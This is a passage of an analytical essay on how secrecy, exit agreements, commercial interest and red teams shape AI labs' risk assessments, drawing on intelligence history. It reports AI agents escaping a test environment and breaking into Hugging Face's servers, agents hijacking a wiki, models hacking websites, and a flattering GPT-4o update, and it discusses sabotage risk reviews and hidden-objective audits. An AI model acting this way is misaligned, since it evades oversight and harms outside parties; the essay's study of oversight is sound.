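In 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman's claim was incorrect, and answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift from its original non-profit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account is right.

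These allegations concern what one executive told people, which is a different problem from compartmentalization, but the two are connected. A board that hears about the company mainly from its chief executive can't easily detect an omission, whether the cause is dishonesty, haste or a misunderstanding. In the India case, the board found out because an employee happened to talk to a director. Strict compartmentalization would make such conversations rarer.

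An episode from 2025 looks more like NASA's problem. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the formal tests and a trial with users had looked good. It also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the process for approving releases. The people making the decision heard the testers' concerns but gave them too little weight, and they apparently had no regular way to learn what the researchers knew.

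None of these cases shows a team misjudging a model because a secrecy rule hid another team's finding. Such a mistake would be hard for outsiders to discover, and perhaps for insiders too, since someone would have to see both teams' information to notice it.

### The case for compartments

Labs worry a lot about losing secrets through their own staff. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit in which xAI, Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The suit is evidence that labs worry about such losses, but it doesn't establish that a theft took place. Still, the government leaks show how much one person with broad access can take, and a lab can't recall a stolen model.

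Keeping teams apart can also improve their judgment, because they can't copy each other's mistakes. Suppose four teams estimate how often a model will succeed at a dangerous task, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the four estimates will typically be off by only 5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 8 points. If three teams adopt the first team's answer, the average will still typically be off by 10 points.

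Separation has this benefit only if the teams have different evidence or judge it differently. In the hidden profile, the four teams never spoke to each other and still made the same mistake, because they all relied on the same three facts.

A lab could get most of the benefits of both independent judgment and shared evidence by keeping its teams apart while they form their first judgments and then having them exchange facts. Much of this exchange needn't put valuable secrets at risk. An evaluator can tell other teams that better prompting doubled a model's success rate without giving them the prompts, and people assessing risk seldom need a copy of the weights. Sharing is harder when a result is dangerous in itself, such as a method that worked for a weapons task, because even a short summary could tell someone what to try.

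## How confidentiality duties and commercial interest filter warnings

Even when a researcher at a lab finds something worrying and understands why it matters, the people who could act on it may never hear about it. The researcher may stay quiet for fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement or making trouble for the team. A manager may leave the finding out of a report, and an executive may decide not to publish the report.

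Each of these people may usually pass warnings on, and together they can still stop most of them. Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, the lab's researchers will certainly find it, and they never raise false alarms. The finding then has to get past four people, each of whom passes it on 80% of the time. It reaches the board with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the board would hear nothing 59% of the time even if the flaw were real. If the board hears nothing, the odds of a flaw fall from 1/4 to:

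1/4 × 0.59 = 0.15, which is a probability of about 13%.

With only one such person in the way, silence would lower the probability to about 5%. So a board can't tell how reassuring silence is unless it knows roughly how likely bad news is to reach it.

### The promise to keep secrets

Daniel Ellsberg, who had warned Kissinger about the effects of clearances, writes in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that officials rarely speak out partly because they fear for their clearances, jobs and pensions. He thinks shame also holds them back. An agency offers access to secrets as an honour, a sign that an admired group trusts the newcomer. Keeping the promise of secrecy then becomes almost part of the person's identity, and breaking it feels shameful even when the secret is dangerous to others.

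The group also punishes people who break the promise of secrecy. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial over the Pentagon Papers ended in 1973, almost none of his former colleagues would be seen in the same room with him. People make the promise before they learn the secret, so they can't weigh the promise against duties they might later have to other people. Ellsberg had lied about the Papers to a close friend at RAND who had a top secret clearance but wasn't authorised to know about them. He says that lying came easily because it had long been part of the job.

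Ellsberg says officials share secrets informally when it helps their boss or agency. If he is right, secrecy rules block bad news more than good news, and anyone who relies on what leaks out gets too favourable a picture. He adds in *Secrecy & Whistleblowing* that powerful men wouldn't confide in an adviser who might ever challenge their policies in public. An adviser could therefore lose access for publicly criticising a policy, even without revealing a secret.

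Ellsberg thinks much of this applies to companies, and mentions the tobacco industry and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. All the wrongs on his list stayed hidden for a long time, so it can't show how often insiders speak up early enough to prevent one. AI researchers also depend less on a single group than he did. They can move to another lab, and many have friends at safety organisations who would admire them for speaking out. Fear of ostracism is probably weaker in AI labs than it was at the Pentagon, but lab employees can have much more money at stake.

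### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or do anything else that might harm its finances or reputation, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. It threatened to take back the shares that employees had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, or to block their sale, if they refused. Those who signed took on unlimited personal liability for any such harm they later caused.

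Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that signatories could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed. Former staff could still praise the company, so their public statements were likely to be more favourable than their private views.

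Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then described documents leaked to Vox that contained such threats and that Altman and other senior executives had reportedly signed. People sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that he knew.

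On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also apologised and promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release people from existing obligations unless they were mutual. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

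No one has shown that these agreements suppressed a particular warning about a model, though evidence of that would have been hard to find while the agreements were in force. Withdrawing them left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, and employees who own shares still have a reason not to say things that would lower the share price.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

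The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many dangers from AI don't involve breaking any law. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to criticise their company publicly, provided they protected its trade secrets. Under their proposal, employees would reveal confidential information to the public only after other routes had failed.

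OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Information reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since updated their whistleblower policies, and that both had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When a Berlin group that supports AI whistleblowers asked companies to publish their policies, one that the report doesn't name sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

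California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects some warnings from employees. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their complaint.

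Employees need not allege a crime, which addresses the signatories' complaint that many dangers are legal. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger would have to rely on more general laws. The law also does not protect reports to independent safety organisations or the public, both of which the signatories wanted covered.

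Anonymity is also harder to provide in a compartmentalized company. If only three people have seen a test result, an anonymous complaint about it must have come from one of them. Leaks are easier to trace for the same reason. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff feed news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. The report rests on a single source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but employees who have read it may still be more cautious.

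### The firings of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. A few weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

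OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and says a "thorough investigation" found clear violations.

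Nolan (2026) adds in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that some of the information at issue reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A lab has good reason to guard such information, no matter who receives it. She also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks existing law doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups and probably shouldn't.

Outsiders can't judge the firings without knowing what the researchers shared, but the firings could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is still safe to say to an evaluator. The cautious ones will say less than the rules allow, as the FBI analyst did in 2001. OpenAI could reduce this effect by describing the violations more precisely, though that might reveal some of what it wants to protect.

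OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a critical internal memo and refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. This is only his side, but both disputes show how hard it is for outsiders to tell punishment for dissent from ordinary enforcement of confidentiality.

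### What companies choose to study, record and publish

With most findings, no one ever has to decide whether to break a rule, because managers have already decided what to investigate and who will see the results. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) describe four ways companies can keep others from learning about risks, which they derive from the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. They are more tentative about AI developers, saying that these companies often control information about risk and may have incentives to conceal or distort it.

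The table illustrates each practice with a well-known case from another industry, beside the nearest public evidence from AI labs.

| Practice | Case from another industry | Nearest evidence from AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research people do | From 1954 US cigarette companies funded research into causes of disease other than smoking | Labs choose most of the tests, but there is little evidence that they avoid tests for fear of the results |
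| Controlling who sees the results | DuPont paid a penalty in 2005 to settle charges that it had withheld data on the chemical PFOA | Researchers say Google DeepMind held back unflattering papers |
| Shaping how far people trust the evidence | A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was the company's product | No clear public case |
| Avoiding recognition of the risk | Tobacco executives told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive | Lab leaders have openly said that AI could cause human extinction, though they may be slower to admit specific problems |

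The evidence is strongest for control over who sees the results. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. The delay may have resulted from confusion rather than concealment, but during those months nobody outside the company could consider the incident when judging its models.

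A company may also have a legal reason not to write a finding down. In a US lawsuit the other side can usually demand internal documents, and a memo warning of a danger is powerful evidence against a company that went ahead anyway. Ezell and Bucknall's proposals include expanding legal privileges, which might protect candid internal reviews from use in court, much as many US states protect hospitals' reviews of medical errors. But a company could use the same privilege to hide negligence.

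### Safety research that stays inside

Labs may also hold back research on how to make models safe. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" when the motive is commercial. A lab that can prevent some fault in its models may want customers to think that only its models are safe. It might also withhold a technique that is too expensive to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. The essay expresses confidence that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confidence about why, and says harmless reasons probably explain most of it.

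One reason not to publish is that writing a good paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next model. Some safety research could also help competitors or criminals. And a preliminary result might cause a false alarm, which would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

Employees' accounts of publishing vary even within one company. Calvin French-Owen wrote that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI does publish most of its work relevant to extinction risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who used to work there, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish about the risks of very advanced AI. Miles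 Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The two Anthropic researchers consulted for the essay were more positive. One said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though neither claimed that it publishes everything.

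These recollections come from a few people, several of whom left unhappy. One of them, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the essay's author that it is much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This filter could mislead readers even if every published paper were accurate. Suppose a lab finds ten problems and solves five. If it publishes all five solved problems but only one of the unsolved ones, readers will think the lab has solved 83% of the problems it finds, when the true figure is 50%. The lab's own staff could make the same mistake about problems that other teams have found.

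### Commercial interest as a rival explanation

Commercial interest could explain many of these examples more simply than secrecy does. Labs make money from their models, and people readily believe what benefits them financially. In 2024, OpenAI employees claimed that the company was putting profits and growth first, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition encourages companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. If commercial interest is the cause, a lab that published everything would still underestimate the risks of its own products.

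The two explanations predict different mistakes. Overrated secrets can push either way, whereas interest should push mainly towards reassurance. Suppose assessors start at 20% and receive two confidential results, one reassuring with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and one alarming with a ratio of 2. Weighed correctly, these cancel out:

1/4 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/4, which is still 20%.

Assessors who overrate both, treating them as 1/5 and 5, also end at 20%. But if they exaggerate only the reassuring result, because it is the one they hoped for, they get:

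1/4 × 1/5 × 2 = 1/10, which is a probability of about 9%.

A lab that has kept its past risk estimates could look for this pattern by checking whether its assessors revised them more after good news than after equally strong bad news. It could also show the same confidential results to outside evaluators who own no shares in the company. If the evaluators were consistently more worried than the staff, access to those results could not explain the difference. The staff's financial interest might explain it, but so might their attachment to a model they had built.

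Secrecy and commercial interest can also combine. A company that wants to hear good news can choose which results to share, and secrecy keeps others from noticing what is missing. *Catastrophic Liability* makes the related point that companies' safety claims are difficult or impossible to check when development is opaque. The exit agreements combined secrecy and interest by using employees' shares to enforce silence. Reducing secrecy could therefore help even if interest is the main cause of the errors.

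### Alarmed insiders

Many of the people with the most to gain from AI are very worried about it, so commercial interest does not always make people complacent. In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers, including top executives of three leading labs, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that US lawmakers responded to an Anthropic researcher's public warning that month by calling for new rules.

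Such warnings are evidence that commercial interest doesn't decide everyone's opinion, but they are weaker evidence of how access to secrets affects judgment. Some people join labs because they already fear AI and want to make it safer, so they may have been alarmed before they learned any secrets. Insiders who speak publicly are also unlikely to be typical of those who don't. And even if secret evidence did alarm them, they may have weighed it correctly.

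Critics reply that alarm is good for business. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's stock market listing. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity is also a claim to investors that the technology is powerful. It may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

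Alarm has commercial drawbacks for AI companies, since it gives regulators a reason to intervene and customers a reason to hesitate. Treating both reassurance and alarm as signs of commercial interest also risks making the theory that such interest shapes labs' statements impossible to test, because nothing a lab said could count against it.

A more careful version of the argument is that a company gains most from warnings that make AI in general sound powerful and from reassurance about its own products, and very little from admitting that its own safeguards failed. The 2023 statement and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki both fit this version, though two examples can't establish it. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity is harder to interpret because it both disclosed a danger and advertised an ability.

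The most informative findings would be those that make a model look neither powerful nor safe, such as a monitoring system that missed most of what it was meant to catch. If a lab reports these as quickly as it reports impressive but dangerous abilities, commercial interest is probably not distorting its disclosures very much. To measure the difference, a researcher would need to know when the lab made each finding, including those it never published.

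## Red teams and appointed dissenters

A lab can appoint critics who already have access to its secrets, or clear a few outsiders, to challenge its conclusions without making those secrets public. Such a group is called a red team, but AI labs more often use that term for adversarial testing, which produces evidence about a model by attacking it to find its flaws. In this section, a red team is a group that challenges the organisation's reasoning, and its members may never use the model.

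Anthropic has both a red team and appointed dissenters. According to the forum discussion *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing*, its Frontier Red Team draws out what models can do, while its Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail.

Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get weapons advice from a model and fail every time. The testers have done their job, but a red team might object to calling the risk low. A model that gave such advice on 0.3% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000, and someone who made 10,000 attempts could expect to succeed about 30 times.

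How much a red team can achieve depends largely on how the organisation sets it up. Whoever appoints the members can pick people who are likely or unlikely to object. Members who see only the finished report can check its reasoning but not its facts. If the team reports to the manager whose work it criticises, that manager can suppress the criticism. If nobody is required to respond to the criticism, leaders can ignore it.

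### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised appointed dissent as a cure for what he called groupthink. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for consent, and put pressure on anyone who objects. One of his main examples was President Kennedy's decision to back the Cuban exiles' 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed within three days.

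Secrecy made that decision worse. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, heard about the plan and asked to have his experts study it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, refused because only a few people were supposed to know about it. Janis listed insulation from outside experts among the causes of groupthink, and compartmentalization imposes that insulation. Janis advised leaders to hold back their own opinions, invite outside experts, and appoint a devil's advocate at each meeting to argue against the group's preferred choice.

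Later researchers found less support for the theory than its fame suggests. Janis chose most of his cases because they were fiascos, so he couldn't tell how often successful groups behave in the same way. Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory on historical cases in 1992. They found that the symptoms of groupthink were associated with faulty procedures and structure, such as insulation and a domineering leader, but not with close ties between members. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using records declassified since Janis wrote, that political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs better than a wish for harmony. If so, a devil's advocate who attacked the military plan might not have changed Kennedy's mind.

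Tetlock's result suggests that an AI lab with quarrelling factions can still fall into groupthink if the people making a decision hear only from each other.

### Assigned dissent and real dissent

In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, participants read an expert's report on a business problem and then make predictions or recommend a plan. Some also read a critique of the expert's assumptions. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, they read a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

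Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research found benefits from both techniques. But the usual comparison was with people who relied on unchallenged expert advice. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra material in the critique rather than from the disagreement. Participants also had little reason to defend the expert, whereas lab staff may be judging a model they spent a year building.

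In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with an assigned devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's true opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. This is evidence about how widely people think, but not about whether they estimate risk correctly.

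In another experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) put 201 employees and managers in groups of three and let each group look for more information after its members had formed preferences. Groups that disagreed from the start searched in a more balanced way than groups that agreed, and real disagreement improved the balance more than appointing a devil's advocate did. One likely reason is that everyone knows an advocate is playing a part, so nobody has to consider whether the advocate might be right.

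Organisations may like appointing a devil's advocate because the dissent isn't real, which also makes it less effective. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes devil's advocacy as "pretend dissent", favoured by people who want the stimulation of disagreement without the dislike it causes. Their caution has some basis, since De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that work teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform somewhat worse, although teams that are already failing probably argue more.

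These results suggest that a lab should choose critics who really doubt its conclusion. The United States tried something close to this in 1976, using critics who had strong doubts and access to secret information.

### Team B

Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Critics said the estimates understated the threat, and they had some reason to, since in the 1960s the agencies had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted other outsiders to see all the secret data and write a competing estimate. The Los Angeles Times (1993) recounts that William Colby, the CIA director, rejected the idea in 1975, but that in 1976 President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. Colby's successor, George Bush, approved the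 competing estimate.

The outsiders became known as Team B. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The Pipes panel's report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), describes its mandate as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate allowed, but nobody asked for the best case that they were less ambitious.

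The choice of members pushed in the same direction. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, which is very critical of the panel, Pipes later said he picked Paul Wolfowitz as his main adviser because Richard Perle, a hawkish Senate aide, had recommended him highly. Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that contemporaries and later scholars have generally interpreted the episode in light of this hardline membership.

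Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Much of its report proved too alarming. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. American intelligence had also found no sign that the Soviet Union was using a system to detect submarines without sound, but the panel suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. As with the inspections in Iraq, a search that found nothing should have made the panel at least slightly less suspicious.

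The panel's defenders pointed out that the Soviet military really did plan to fight with nuclear weapons. But a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. The regular analysts were not much better at forecasting weapons. A 1989 CIA review found that official estimates since the mid-1970s had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the outsiders contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s.

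The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 without trying to judge whose estimates were right. In its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the committee found that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it said the contribution of the panel on Soviet objectives was less valuable because the panel reflected only one segment of opinion.

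By several accounts, Pipes's senior colleagues on Team B also overwhelmed the CIA's much younger analysts in debate. A lab that judged its red team by who won the argument could likewise mistake debating skill for accuracy.

The wording of a red team's brief affects how much anyone can learn from its verdict. Suppose a lab's leaders think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They ask one team whether a good case can be made that the model is dangerous, and another whether it is dangerous.

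| Brief | Says "yes" if the model is dangerous | Says "yes" if it is safe | Leaders' estimate after "yes" | Leaders' estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a good case be made for danger? | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Is the model dangerous? | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |

A team looking for a case will usually find one, so its "yes" should hardly change anyone's mind. Its "no" is more informative than the other team's because the team was looking hard for a "yes". Leaders who get a "yes" should focus less on the verdict than on the team's specific claims, which they can check.

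### The CIA's Red Cell

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet decided to set up the Red Cell, a small group of contrarian thinkers who would warn of threats that the agency's ordinary analysts might miss. He told them to say things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. The Red Cell has worked as a semi-independent unit inside the CIA ever since, and in 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to carry out alternative analysis of this kind.

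There is little public evidence of the Red Cell's effect. Its papers are mostly secret, and many describe unlikely possibilities rather than make forecasts that could be scored. WikiLeaks published two of them in 2010. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other suggested ways to keep up West European support for the war in Afghanistan, including publicity for Afghan women, which is advice on carrying out a policy rather than a challenge to it.

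The CIA's contrarian unit was a year old when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed that failure partly on groupthink, and found that the agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocates to test their assumption that Iraq had weapons. Although the unit existed, nobody made sure that contrarians examined this central assumption.

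Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the National Counterterrorism Center assigned a red team to assess whether he was in the suspected house. At least one member put the chance at only about 40%, while some CIA analysts were over 90% sure. The raid went ahead and he was there, but one event can't show which group was better calibrated. The president did at least learn how far people with access to the same evidence disagreed.

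### Internal challenge at AI labs

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is the best-documented internal red team at a frontier lab. Its head calls it a "second line of defense" in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Other staff run the evaluations and build the safeguards, and his team then looks for flaws in their work.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the first time the company published this kind of challenge to a full risk report. The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, might sabotage the company's work in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Two members of the stress-testing team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote a critique.

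The setup avoided several of the weaknesses described above. According to Anthropic (2025), the reviewers saw every passage that the company had removed from the public version and commented on whether the removals were justified. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the report's authors, says that the reviewers also checked the facts and independently analysed many of the results. METR received an unredacted draft of the reviewers' critique, which made it harder for the company to soften the criticism unnoticed (METR, 2025).

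Ziegler and Hubinger agreed with the report's risk rating but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning a more accurate guide to what it is doing. They credit the drafting and both reviews, including one by METR, so it is impossible to tell what the internal team achieved by itself. The edits made in response to the reviews clarified the existing situation but did not add safeguards. Bowman and colleagues also rejected some of the criticism and published before settling every disagreement.

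The stakes were fairly low, because Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4 and nobody had to delay a model if the reviewers objected. The company has kept up the practice, and METR (2026) received a draft of the stress-testing team's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Under Anthropic's policy, the board sees the internal criticism of each risk report, so executives can't easily suppress it. But the policy doesn't require them to answer the criticism or explain why they rejected it.

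Reviewers can also have less time to challenge a decision when challenge is most needed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi (2026) says that the review before staff began using Model 2, an unreleased model, was much shorter than usual and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so the public will not be able to find anything that review missed.

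In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable risk report from another frontier lab. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review risks internally, but their members help the company reach a decision rather than argue against the one it is about to make. Neither company appears to have published a signed internal critique of one of its own risk assessments.

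### What an internal red team can reach

Ellsberg warned Kissinger that people with access to secrets stop listening to people without it. An internal red team is well placed to deal with this problem because its members have seen the secrets, so colleagues can't dismiss them for lacking access and have to answer their arguments. The team can also ask whether staff trust a confidential test for good reasons, though its members may overrate secret evidence too.

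A red team could help with hidden profiles if its members are allowed to look into every project. If the lab clears them for only a few, they become one more team with part of the evidence. Even with full access, they have to know what to ask, as the June 2001 meeting between FBI and CIA staff showed.

A harder problem is that internal critics lack the same information their colleagues lack, even when they share the company's secrets. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", relying partly on filters meant to block such help. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026.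 Zvi says the August report revised the February rating to "low". A critic who accepted the company's description of its filters in February could have argued well and still missed the gap, because finding it required checking the traffic.

Zvi lists other faults that Anthropic was slow to notice. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI deception out of training data had failed for several generations of models, partly because teams had misunderstood each other. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". As far as the public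 can tell, these incidents influenced the rating more than any internal critic did.

Critics who share their colleagues' training and outlook are more likely to miss the same flaws. Suppose the team writing a risk report overlooks a serious flaw 20% of the time, and a red team working alone would too. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 12% of the time if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the red team prevents far fewer errors than would be expected from its own 20% miss rate.

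An internal team is least able to correct for commercial interest. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but employees who review a report usually own company shares. They could also lose their jobs, and after OpenAI's firings in October 2026, critics at any lab may wonder how far they can safely go. A lab could reduce the fear of being fired by letting the board appoint the team and guaranteeing members' jobs for a fixed term, though members would still own shares.

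Anthropic has also tried using Claude, which has no shares or career to protect, as a critic. According to Zvi, the August report includes a review in which Claude raised a concern, which Zvi shared, about the evidence from alignment tests. A model can read a 186-page document quickly and may notice contradictions that tired people miss. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the report partly assesses whether models like it are trustworthy, so its reassurance should count for less than its objections.

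A lab could measure how good its red team is by planting faults for it to find. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. To test a red team that reviews risk reports rather than models, a few trusted staff could insert errors into draft reports, such as an overstated success rate for a filter or a missing test result, and count how many the team caught. They would have to keep the altered drafts away from anyone making a real decision, and include some errors that a reader could find only by checking the raw data.

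## Structured analytic techniques

Structured analytic techniques are meant to improve an assessment while analysts are still working on it, whereas appointed critics usually arrive after it is written. Each technique is a step-by-step procedure that makes people write down their assumptions and reasoning so that others can check them. A lab could adopt such procedures cheaply and without showing its secrets to anyone new, so it would be useful to know whether they make judgments more accurate.

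### Why US agencies adopted them

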